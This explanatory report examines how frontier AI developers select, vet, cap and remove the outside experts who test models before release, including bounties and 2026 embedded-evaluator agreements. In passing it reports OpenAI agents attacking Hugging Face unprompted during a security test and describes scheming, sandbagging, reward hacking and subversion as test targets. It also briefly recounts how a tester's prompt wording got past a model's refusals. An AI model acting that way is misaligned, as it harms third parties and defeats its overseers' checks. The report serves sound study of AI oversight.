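# Developer Approval of the Individual Experts Who Test Frontier AI Models Before Release

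## External testing of AI models before release

In external testing, people outside an AI company probe its models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, often before the public can use them. The companies are developers of frontier models, chiefly OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). A frontier model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the limit of what such systems can do at the time. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests these models, picks systems likely to match or surpass the state of the art, using the amount of training computation as a rough guide. The institute concedes in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its first year, that this method could miss other risky systems.

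Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Until the developer releases the model, every checkpoint is a pre-release model stored on computers the developer controls, so outsiders can't test one unless the developer grants access. Developers usually decide which organisations get access, and often which named people.

### Why test before release, and for what

When testers find a danger after launch, everyone with an account can already reach it. Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone can then run a copy, and no one can recall the copies. Testing before release gives the developer time to strengthen safeguards or hold the model back. UK AISI also tests after release, and would like to repeat its tests whenever a developer gives a model new tools or outsiders discover new ways to draw out its abilities.

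Models can also cause harm before they go on sale. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that act on computer systems by themselves) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during one of OpenAI's own security tests. The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026) reports that nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face.

UK AISI's testers examine whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons or mount a cyberattack. They also test how far it can carry out long sequences of actions with little human oversight, how well its safeguards withstand attack, and whether it can manipulate people's beliefs. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models, specialises in deception. It looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal that its developer did not intend. Its catalogue of tests, *Scheming research*, includes a check of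 OpenAI's July 2026 model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. Testers also watch for sandbagging, in which a model notices that it is being tested and does badly on purpose.

The American and British government institutes ran their first joint evaluation in November 2024, on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, the model solved 90% of the non-expert cyber tasks and 36% of those at apprentice level. It fell short of human experts on biology questions, though it beat them in some instances when it had specialised software. The testers also got it to give answers that its safeguards should have blocked. The scores are long out of date, but UK AISI still describes the same method for its tests in general, comparing a model with humans and older models and then attacking its safeguards.

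### Kinds of outside testing

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) divides the company's work with outside assessors into independent evaluation, methodology review and subject-matter expert probing, and treats red teaming separately. Embedded evaluation became an industry commitment only in 2026.

In an independent evaluation, an outside team uses its own methods to reach its own conclusion about one of the model's abilities. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measured the model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, ran its Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI gave the evaluators early checkpoints, some of its own test results and versions of the model with fewer safeguards.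 Several organisations could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, because sandbagging and scheming may not be visible anywhere else.

In a methodology review, outsiders check the developer's test instead of running their own. OpenAI used this approach for gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights it published in 2025. It was worried that someone malicious could buy computing power and train the published models further until they became dangerous in biology or hacking. OpenAI did that training itself to see how dangerous the result would be, and over several weeks showed outside assessors its method and evidence. The assessors' recommendations changed the final procedure, and OpenAI published which ones it adopted and why it rejected the others. Its reason for choosing review over independent evaluation was that few bodies outside the major AI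 companies have the infrastructure for such experiments. That is plausible, but reviewers still depend on evidence that the developer produced.

In subject-matter expert probing, specialists try the model on problems from their own work. For GPT-5 and for ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer, a panel of experts devised complete biological scenarios and worked through them with the model. They then scored how much its guidance would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI collected the scores through surveys and reported the exercise in the two system cards, the documents in which a developer describes a model's testing. Scores in this kind of test are the experts' own judgements, so they could change with the choice of panel, unlike scores on a fixed set of machine-graded questions.

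OpenAI uses "red teaming" to mean stress-testing particular safeguards, with the tester acting as an attacker who tries to get past them. Microsoft's AI Red Team spent several weeks testing a version of GPT-5 with more than 70 experts, according to a system card passage quoted in miclchen's blog post *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. The post also notes that Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor, so these testers were outsiders only in a limited sense. UK AISI uses the term more broadly. Its expert red teamers also explore what a model can do, either by working step by step through a set scenario, such as a specific crime, or by pursuing an open goal, such as "make a lot of money". A reader who sees "external red teaming" in a system card therefore has to check which activity it refers to.

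Embedded evaluation places external testers inside a developer's offices or systems for weeks or months. In the leading example, from October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Embedded evaluators can follow a model through training and internal use, while other testers usually see a few checkpoints through a remote connection.

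### Helpful-only models

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, which makes it harder to test what the models can do. If a model declines to explain how to culture a pathogen, the tester learns only that the safeguard held against that wording, not whether the model could explain it. Safeguards do fail, as the 2024 test of Claude showed, so a cautious tester has to assess what an attacker could get from the model without them.

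Some external testers use a helpful-only model, which OpenAI defines as one that answers any request, even a harmful one. Developers make such versions through post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learnt from its main body of text. The biology panel for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent used a helpful-only model. Organisations that tested GPT-5 on cybersecurity and biosecurity tried it with and without its safeguards, which let them separate the model's underlying ability from the effect of the safeguards.

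Access to a helpful-only model is sensitive because anyone with the login can get everything that the safeguards withhold from the public. A dishonest tester could ask it for help with a weapon, and a careless one could lose the password or store the answers where someone else might find them. By default, OpenAI gives assessors the version of a model it plans to release. It offers helpful-only versions only when an evaluation needs them, under strict security measures. Developers therefore have the most reason to care who runs the tests that reveal the most about the worst dangers.

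### Who the testers are

Nonprofits have done much of the best-known external testing. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 and founded ARC Evals, now METR, within the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. It became a separate organization in December 2023. In TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, from March 2024, Barnes says that she wanted a neutral third party to develop evaluations, and that she had been one of the more openly critical employees at OpenAI.

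Commercial firms also test models, including Pattern Labs, Accenture's AI business Faculty, and Scale AI, which mainly supplies training data to AI companies. Some of these firms have other dealings with the developers. In November 2026, OpenAI chose Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, as one of four organisations for its first embedded assessments. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary on OpenAI's announcement, Mowshowitz (2026) cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and remarks that Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work.

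Government institutes form a smaller group. They include UK AISI and the US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. Government testers can draw on national security information that private testers lack. They can also delegate testing. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reports that in February 2025 the US institute authorised Scale AI to assess models on its behalf.

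Developers also recruit individual specialists, such as biologists or security researchers, directly rather than through an employer. When a developer assembles a panel of them, it picks every member, whereas an evaluator organisation can at least propose its own staff.

All external testing before release depends on the developer's consent. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), Uma Kalkar, Rumman Chowdhury and two co-authors write that companies largely control what testers assess, who conducts the tests and what becomes public, because they hold the data, logs and model access that an evaluation needs. All four work at evaluation bodies and so have a stake in the matter. Outside evaluations typically happen when a company opts in or commissions and pays for them. Government institutes also need consent, since the American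 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic are voluntary. Of the American state laws that Kalkar and colleagues list as enacted, only one, in Illinois, requires large developers to undergo independent audits, once a year starting in 2028.

### From GPT-4 to the White House Accord

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before the model's release, and says it has supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints since that launch. METR, then called ARC Evals, worked with both OpenAI and Anthropic in these early years. The UK AI Safety Institute began work in November 2023.

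External testing before release remained limited in 2024. That March, METR had 20 employees and was, according to TIME, the only safety-testing organisation to have partnered with leading AI companies. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May, METR and Apollo Research assessed it only after the text version was public, according to the system card passage in a forum post, *gpt 4o system card*. Individual red teamers, however, had been working on snapshots of the model since early March. Google gave outside groups a checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro for some weeks that year.

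The group of outside testers grew as governments became involved. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the American institute access to new models before and after release, and the joint test of Claude followed in November. By 2025 OpenAI was giving outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates, according to its answers to a questionnaire from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety (*Indicator Survey Responses 02*, 2025). OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the two government institutes as its partners.

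More organisations gained access to models before release, but they seldom had long to test them. miclchen compiled the access times that developers and testers have disclosed. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked its work, so individual figures deserve some caution.

| Model | Release | External tester | Disclosed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
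| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Under the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of the most serious risks. UK AISI estimates that its most thorough tests, with full expert red teaming, take several weeks. Apollo Research had so little time with Claude Opus 4.6 that it declined to give any formal assessment. Many developers do not disclose how long testing lasted, so the table may not represent the industry.

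In early 2026, METR tried a format that was not tied to release dates. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating developers shared their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and information about how they used and monitored AI in-house. METR wrote each developer a private report, and each developer approved which of its non-public information could appear in the public report.

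After the Hugging Face attack, the companies promised much more. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down and committed the company to giving third-party evaluators "permanent, employee-level access" to its systems. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept to its safety measures, report on incidents and assess models during training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day that independent evaluators with employee-like access were "a great idea, and we will do the same" (Financial Express, *We must slow the pace*, 2026).

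On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories agreed to maintain technical controls, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee all three. The Accord is voluntary and creates no new law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not specify a single testing method or set up a common, government-appointed auditor, so each company finds its own.

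Anthropic brought in METR in October, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Critics in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected that the access OpenAI offered fell far short of what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agreed, though he thought the four organisations were good picks. OpenAI had still chosen them itself, and experts had told Reuters in October, in a report carried by CNA, that evaluators' independence was in doubt because developers choose them.

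## The ways a developer controls who tests its models

The complaint that developers choose their own evaluators can refer to several different powers. A developer may choose an organisation and let it select the staff, or vet each staff member individually. It may also invite individuals directly, without going through an organisation. The table lists seven forms of control and how much choice each leaves to an evaluator organisation.

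| Form of control | What the developer decides | What the evaluator organisation still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of organisation | Which bodies get access at all | Which of its staff do the work |
| Direct recruitment | Which individuals to invite | Nothing, since no organisation stands in between |
| Named-person approval | Whether to accept each person the organisation proposes | Whom to propose |
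| Vetting | Whether each person meets stated criteria | Which of the people who pass will take part |
| Exclusion | Which ties or past jobs rule a person out | Whom to send from everyone else |
| Cap on numbers | How many people may take part | Who fills the places |
| Removal | Whether someone already admitted may carry on | Whether to send a replacement, if the terms allow one |

Developers often combine these controls, and the combination matters more than any one alone. For example, a cap of five testers barely restricts an evaluator organisation that chooses the five itself, but if the developer chooses them, it can easily cite the cap to explain why it refused someone.

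### Choosing the organisation

A developer's widest power is deciding whether to invite outside testers at all. Google writes in a submission to the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, that it "may use additional external evaluators" if it needs their expertise to judge how close a model is to the danger thresholds in its safety framework. Google decides whether it needs that expertise. Anthropic did invite outsiders for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, both government institutes tested several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers before the models' release. These classifiers are filters that spot and block attempts to get round a model's safeguards.

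The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, has described how its members choose outside evaluators. It calls for "careful assessor selection" because evaluators' methods vary in quality. It says assessors should know the relevant field, be good at drawing out what a model can do, and show that they can handle sensitive access before receiving it. These criteria are sensible, but the Forum also says that accreditation for assessors is at an early stage, so for now each developer judges for itself whether an assessor meets them.

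Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers who grant non-public access typically do so through bespoke contracts that the public rarely sees. They want standardised terms to stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. Several of them work for evaluator organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, so they know these contracts from the evaluator's side and have an interest in better ones.

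Secrecy makes it hard to document developers' approval of individual testers. In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors. The excerpts cover confidentiality and publication, but not which staff an assessor may assign to the work. OpenAI may have had no right to refuse individuals, or it may have left that clause out of the excerpts. The main evidence on approval of individuals comes from the 2026 agreements with embedded evaluators.

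### Recruiting individuals directly

For GPT-4, OpenAI recruited many of its testers one at a time. The Financial Times (2023) interviewed some of them, including Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi and the only African tester, who noticed biased answers about particular groups. Another tester, Pakzad, found that the model invented more names, numbers and events in Farsi than in English. When a developer recruits testers this way, its choice of whom to invite determines which languages and professions the testing covers.

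Some recruitment was casual. Nathan Labenz worked at Waymark, a small company that uses AI to make video advertisements, and got early access to GPT-4 in 2022 as a customer. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with a podcast, that he asked OpenAI's staff whether he could join a safety review, and they invited him to the red team's Slack channel. He wrote in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, published in November 2023, that the group had about 30 people, that only half were engaged, and that most had little skill at prompting a model. Labenz had given up his other work to test GPT-4 for 80 hours a week, so his standard for engagement was high.

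OpenAI (2023) then made the process more formal with its Red Teaming Network, a standing pool of paid experts whom it could call on at any stage of a model's development, instead of selecting experts separately before each big launch. Until 1 December 2023 the company took applications from experts in 26 listed fields, including chemistry, cybersecurity, anthropology and child safety, as well as other fields. Applicants did not need experience with AI, and a member might give as little as five hours a year.

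OpenAI selected members of the network twice, first for admission and then for each project. It listed "some criteria" for admission, including expertise in a relevant field, a passion for improving AI safety, no conflicts of interest, and diversity of background and geography, but did not say which of these an applicant had to meet. For each project, it picked members according to "the right fit" and promised to bring in new perspectives in later rounds. Someone could be admitted and then hear nothing for a long time. OpenAI described the network as a complement to outside governance practices such as third-party audits.

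The biology panels for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 show how little a developer has to disclose about direct recruitment. In its account of its external testing, OpenAI writes that it "invited a panel of subject-matter experts", but it does not name them, say how many there were or explain how it found them.

OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* describes an employee who looks for new outside experts to work with, helps write the questions and success criteria for biology tests, and assesses the quality of the resulting reports. One employee can therefore suggest the tester, shape the test and assess the report, so the result can hardly be called an outside check. Many research projects run like this, and it may be the quickest way to learn something useful about a model.

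### Invitation-only bounties

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who find flaws in a product. Many software bounties accept reports from anyone, but the big developers' biology bounties admit only people the developer has approved.

OpenAI ran its first bio bug bounty in July 2025 (OpenAI's *Bio bug bounty* (2025)) and a second that August (OpenAI's *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025)). OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) had much the same terms. Each time, the company invited people from "a vetted list of trusted bio red-teamers" and also considered new applicants. In the GPT-5.5 round, it offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak, in this case a single prompt that would get the model to answer all five of OpenAI's biosafety questions without triggering its moderation system. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward and made the bounty a continuing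 private programme.

In 2025, OpenAI asked applicants for their name, affiliation, a short track record and a 150-word plan. By July 2026, it asked only for name, affiliation and experience. It did not publish its criteria for accepting applicants in either year, or how people got onto the vetted list.

Anthropic has run similar programmes through HackerOne, a company that manages bug bounties. The one described in Anthropic's *Model safety bug bounty* comes closest to pre-release testing, because participants got early access to a safety system that Anthropic had not yet deployed. OpenAI's GPT-5 bounty began after the model had gone on sale. According to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, when the company closed a later programme in May 2025, it moved the participants to a new invitation-only bounty on Claude Opus 4. Acceptance into one programme could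 therefore carry over to another.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak and accepts applications at any time, but again gives no criteria for acceptance. Accepted testers may disclose their own participation, but they need Anthropic's agreement to reveal anyone else's. Outsiders therefore cannot easily compile a list of participants, so they could not tell whether Anthropic had, for example, turned away its louder critics, though there is no evidence that it has.

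Anthropic discloses more about how it checks a different group, the users it lets work with models whose output its classifiers do not restrict. It says it vets them by hand, looking at whether their organisation is legitimate, whether they comply with its policies, and how they protect information. Those criteria are broad, but these users at least know what the company will examine, unlike applicants to the bounty.

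### Where vetting turns into choosing

One test of whether a developer is vetting applicants rather than choosing them is whether a competent stranger, given the criteria and an application, would reach the same decision without asking what the developer wanted. Much of what developers call vetting fails this test or can't be assessed.

A selection criterion can be so vague that it works as a veto. One criterion for OpenAI's Red Teaming Network is "Passionate about improving AI safety". An applicant who thinks OpenAI should stop building more powerful models might be the most passionate of all, yet a selector could mark that person down without breaking the rule. "Trusted" and "the right fit" are vague in the same way. OpenAI may have applied all these criteria generously, but a hostile selector could also claim to be following them. Assessing expertise takes judgement too, but outsiders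 can look at an applicant's publications, jobs and past findings, and most would roughly agree.

A fixed criterion can also fail by being so exact that only one expert meets it. Suppose a developer wants a virologist who has handled a particular family of viruses, holds a current security clearance and has already tested language models. Anybody could check those conditions, but only one person might meet them, in which case whoever wrote them has effectively chosen the tester. A developer can also set narrow conditions in good faith. The Frontier Model Forum describes people who combine AI skills with knowledge of biosecurity or cybersecurity as rare, so a reasonable list may leave very few candidates. To tell the two cases apart, outsiders would need to know whether the task requires each condition and whether the developer wrote the list before it knew who would qualify, but they seldom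 learn either.

Seemingly neutral conditions can still affect who gets to test a model. Applicants to OpenAI's biology bounties must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anyone could verify whether an applicant has signed, but the requirement screens out researchers who won't work on findings they can't publish, and these are likely to be the ones who most value their independence. Applicants must also have an existing ChatGPT account. OpenAI controls these accounts, so it could make someone ineligible by closing theirs. Nobody has reported it doing this to keep a tester out, but a condition gives applicants little protection if the developer can cause them to fail it.

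Developers can also reject applicants without giving reasons. Both companies' bounty terms describe what happens to successful applicants but include no commitment to explain rejections. A rejected biologist can't tell whether she lacked experience, applied after the places were filled, or had annoyed somebody. Even if the developer applied strict criteria fairly, the decision would look arbitrary to her. Some applicants to the GPT-5.5 bounty might not even have received a clear rejection, because OpenAI told those who missed the first cohort that it might still accept them in a later one. A developer can have good grounds for withholding its reasons in a particular case, such as a security concern raised by a confidential source, but that is a poor reason for never giving anyone an explanation.

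### Conflicts of interest and limits on numbers

A developer can exclude testers who have conflicts of interest. The criteria for OpenAI's Red Teaming Network included "no conflicts of interest", but the announcement did not define a conflict. A job at Google would presumably count. It's less clear whether OpenAI would have counted shares in Microsoft, its largest investor, or a grant from a group that campaigns against AI companies.

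The definition of a conflict matters because the developer and the public have different concerns. A developer has a motive to keep out people with ties to its rivals, who might leak its secrets, while the public has more reason to worry about testers who depend on the developer. Judging by his own account, Labenz was one of these. OpenAI featured Waymark on its website as a customer, and he writes that he waited about a year to say publicly that GPT-4 would run a scam to trick people into giving up personal information, partly because he feared damaging his relationship with OpenAI. He had kept reporting the problem to the company privately. A developer that writes the exclusion rule might bar a rival's employees but admit its own loyal customers.

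A developer could also reject testers because of their past work, for example if they used to work for the developer or recently tested a rival's model. The bounty terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026 contain no such exclusion.

Written caps on the number of testers are harder to find. OpenAI's bounties admit people in cohorts, which suggests limited places, though the company gives no figure. Labenz counted about 30 members of the GPT-4 red team, but he does not say whether that was a limit or just the number OpenAI had invited so far. Either way, losing one active tester would matter, because he reports that half the members were inactive, which would leave only about 15 people doing the testing.

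### Removing a tester

Removal differs from the other forms of control because the developer already knows what the tester has found. The best-documented case is Labenz's, and nearly everything known about it comes from him.

Labenz spent about two months on OpenAI's red team in 2022. The first version he tested was helpful-only, which he accepted as normal for an early model. OpenAI later supplied a "safety" version that it expected to refuse dangerous requests. Labenz got past its refusals by adding a few words to the prompt that made it look as though the model had already agreed to help. He asked the team whether the model had to meet any conditions before release, and whether OpenAI had a plan for controlling more powerful successors. By his account, the staff were friendly but said they couldn't tell him. He warned them that he felt a duty to tell someone more senior.

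Labenz then consulted a few friends in AI safety research, who advised him to approach OpenAI's board. The board member he met had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it. Soon afterwards, the red team's managers told him on a video call that they were ending his participation because he had been talking to people outside OpenAI. Another red teamer had reported him. Labenz believes this person feared that news of the model's abilities would speed up the race to build more powerful ones.

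OpenAI appears never to have commented publicly on the removal, so its side is known only from Labenz's account. The company had some grounds for removing him, because he had described an unreleased model to outsiders, and a company can't protect confidential information if testers do that freely. Labenz answers that he spoke only to a few trusted people, and that he neither went to the press nor posted anything online. He does not set out the confidentiality terms he had accepted, so it's impossible to say whether OpenAI enforced a rule he knew about or decided on the spot. He also told the story a year later and admits that his memory of the board member's words may have shifted with retelling. But he doesn't seem hostile to OpenAI, since he supported the launch of GPT-4 and praises much of what the company did afterwards.

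Labenz's removal came at the end of the two months, so OpenAI lost little testing, but it did more damage to his standing. When the board member looked into his concerns, the team told her he was not to be trusted. She wrote back to him that she had heard he was "guilty of indiscretions" and would handle the matter internally. The people whose work he had criticised had removed him and also influenced their overseer's opinion of him. Labenz later urged OpenAI to keep its red teamers better informed, and he says the company acknowledged the point and promised to do some things differently.

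In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, a study centred on African evaluation projects, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) count evaluators as controlling their resources only if the provider can't withdraw those resources at its own discretion. Labenz clearly had no such control. Judging by the published terms, participants in the 2026 bounties don't have it either, since neither company lists the grounds for expelling someone or offers a way to appeal.

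### What developers disclose about their testers

Readers of system cards, which Google calls model cards, mostly learn about the organisations that tested a model rather than the individual testers. Anyone can look up who runs METR or SecureBio and what they have published. For Microsoft's red team on GPT-5, readers were told only how many people were on it.

Google has sometimes disclosed less. When it released Gemini 3, Mowshowitz complained on his blog, thezvi, that he did not understand why Google had not named the external testing institutions, and that he could only hope they were reputable. He did credit Google for publishing its safety results along with the model, which it had not done for the previous version. That December, Google DeepMind (2025) listed Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the outside experts who test its models, including Gemini 3, but it ended the list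 with "and more" and did not match testers to tests.

Developers have a decent argument for withholding testers' names, since a biologist known to have used a helpful-only model could attract the attention of people who want the same answers. That argument doesn't apply to the size of a panel, its members' fields, or where the developer found them, and OpenAI's account of its biology panels gave little or none of this information. Developers also don't usually report how many people they turned down. The Frontier Model Forum's list of what makes an outside assessment effective includes rigorous methods, expertise, access and security, but not an explanation of how the developer chose the assessor.

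## What the 2026 agreements with embedded evaluators say about individual staff

A developer can let an organisation test a checkpoint remotely without knowing much about the individual testers. Embedded evaluators work among its engineers for months, with a building pass, a laptop and a login, so it will want to know who they are. The agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI reached with embedded evaluators in autumn 2026 are therefore the most likely place to find written terms on approving named individuals. The public knows their contents from company and evaluator announcements and press reports, which vary a lot in detail. This section starts with Transluce's announcement because it has an explicit clause on who approves its staff.

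### Transluce at OpenAI

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave, agreed to place staff in OpenAI's offices for six weeks from early December 2026. Their job is to review the tests OpenAI uses to catch models that deceive, manipulate or "reward hack", which means scoring well on a task in a way the developer didn't intend. OpenAI agreed to let them use a handful of models, including at least one it keeps for internal use. They may also read raw chains of thought, many transcripts from past training and test runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe.

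According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI "must review and approve" the embedded staff before the pilot and can screen them for issues related to security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The approval requirement gives OpenAI a veto over individual staff, though the listed grounds for screening look more like vetting criteria.

OpenAI can't turn away a researcher for having called for a halt to its training runs if those three grounds are the only ones allowed, but it can if they are merely examples. Transluce's wording fits either reading, because it describes what OpenAI "can" screen for and doesn't rule out other reasons. The contract may well be worded more tightly than the summary in the blog post.

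The three grounds can also be read broadly. A security check could mean looking for a criminal record or ties to a hostile government, which most people would accept. A confidentiality check might exclude someone who once leaked a client's documents, but also someone who has said she would go to the press if she found a serious danger. Transluce does not define a conflict of interest. Shares in Anthropic would surely count, and a former job at OpenAI could too, since the person might be loyal to old colleagues or bitter about them.

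Transluce handles financial conflicts of interest itself. Neither the organisation nor its staff takes payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a temporary workspace. Transluce also points readers to its own policy on independence. Its payment rule protects readers from testers who owe OpenAI something, whereas OpenAI's screening protects the company from testers with outside loyalties.

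Transluce can take disagreements about "access, redactions, or other conditions" to its contact at OpenAI, and then to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that fails, Transluce can raise its concerns with the Committee directly. Refusing a team member presumably counts as one of the "other conditions", though Transluce doesn't say so. The Committee is separate from the managers who would have refused the person, which gives an appeal some value, but it is still part of OpenAI's governance. In a six-week pilot, an evaluator would also be tempted to propose somebody else instead of appealing.

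Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access as the work goes on, and it has promised to report what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It has made no similar promise about staff, so if OpenAI turned down a researcher, the final report might not mention it. Transluce does plan to document its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and it could include staff refusals there. Reporting how many people OpenAI refused, without naming them, would not compromise anyone's privacy.

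The announcement doesn't mention team size, a cooling-off period, supervision, interviews with employees or a rule for removing someone partway through. OpenAI owns the devices and the workspace, so it could stop a tester's work by taking them back, regardless of the contract. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details. If the approval clause carries over, OpenAI will approve the next team after reading what the last one wrote about the company.

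### Apollo's team and the employees it may question

Apollo's pilot is longer, with a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, according to Mowshowitz. The team will look for subversion, meaning a model covertly working against its developer's intentions. It will assess four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Records alone may not settle these claims. A log can record that OpenAI changed a training run halfway through, but the engineer who changed it may be the only person who knows why.

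Apollo's researchers have access only to employees whom OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch. NPR reports that if an employee OpenAI hasn't selected approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't selected.

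Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how this limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer who isn't on the list wants to tell Apollo that her team switched off a monitoring system for a weekend. Apollo can't discuss it with her properly until it has told OpenAI, so she can't pass on the tip in confidence. If they do talk, Apollo can publish what she says only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo has its own evidence, and Apollo can see only records that bear on the agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI has a fair reason for the attestation rule, because engineers misremember things and published errors are hard to take back. Apollo can also report a refusal, which gives OpenAI a reason to attest to true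 claims, but this doesn't help an engineer who wants to stay anonymous.

Employees had recent reason to be careful about talking to evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October, and The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports two of their accounts. Tomek Korbak, the company's main technical contact for METR's Hugging Face investigation, says OpenAI told him he was dismissed over how he communicated with METR. Mikita Balesni says it told him he was speaking too much to third-party safety organisations. OpenAI denies firing anyone for raising safety concerns. Its statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, says an internal investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information.

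The list of approved employees may offer some protection to the people on it, who can talk to Apollo knowing that OpenAI has agreed to the conversation. Korbak, by contrast, says that talking to METR was his job and that this didn't protect him. However, OpenAI chooses who is on the list. It might pick the best-informed people, and Apollo can press for others, but a manager would not necessarily think to put forward the engineers most worried about a training run.

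OpenAI can also withhold material from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo accepted these limits openly. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that Apollo considers employee-level access necessary for a truly independent assessment, and that it sees OpenAI's permission to describe the pilot's conditions and limits publicly as an essential part of the deal.

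### METR and Goodfire at OpenAI

OpenAI plans two assessments with METR. In one, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results, and badly designed rewards can teach it bad habits. METR will set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within "agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements", a phrase Mother Jones criticises as undefined. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be less expansive than METR had proposed in October. OpenAI and METR had reached only a preliminary agreement on the other assessment, which would cover the systems that monitor OpenAI's agents.

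METR's earlier work suggests that such projects involve few people. METR lists a three-week exercise, published in October 2026, in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found new vulnerabilities. In March it had published a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic that one METR employee carried out. Two people from METR and one from Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack from inside OpenAI. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than that of human researchers.

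When a team is this small, rejecting one member may remove half the team or all of it. An organisation with 50 specialists could send a substitute, but expertise in breaking monitoring systems is rare, and the substitute would probably look in different places. A developer that refuses one person can therefore determine which weaknesses anybody looks for, even if its reason is innocent, such as a delayed security check.

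Less is public about Goodfire. It will place researchers at OpenAI and use its own software to monitor training runs and debug unwanted behaviour. Its findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. Mother Jones calls Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four, noting that Goodfire describes its access only as "deep".

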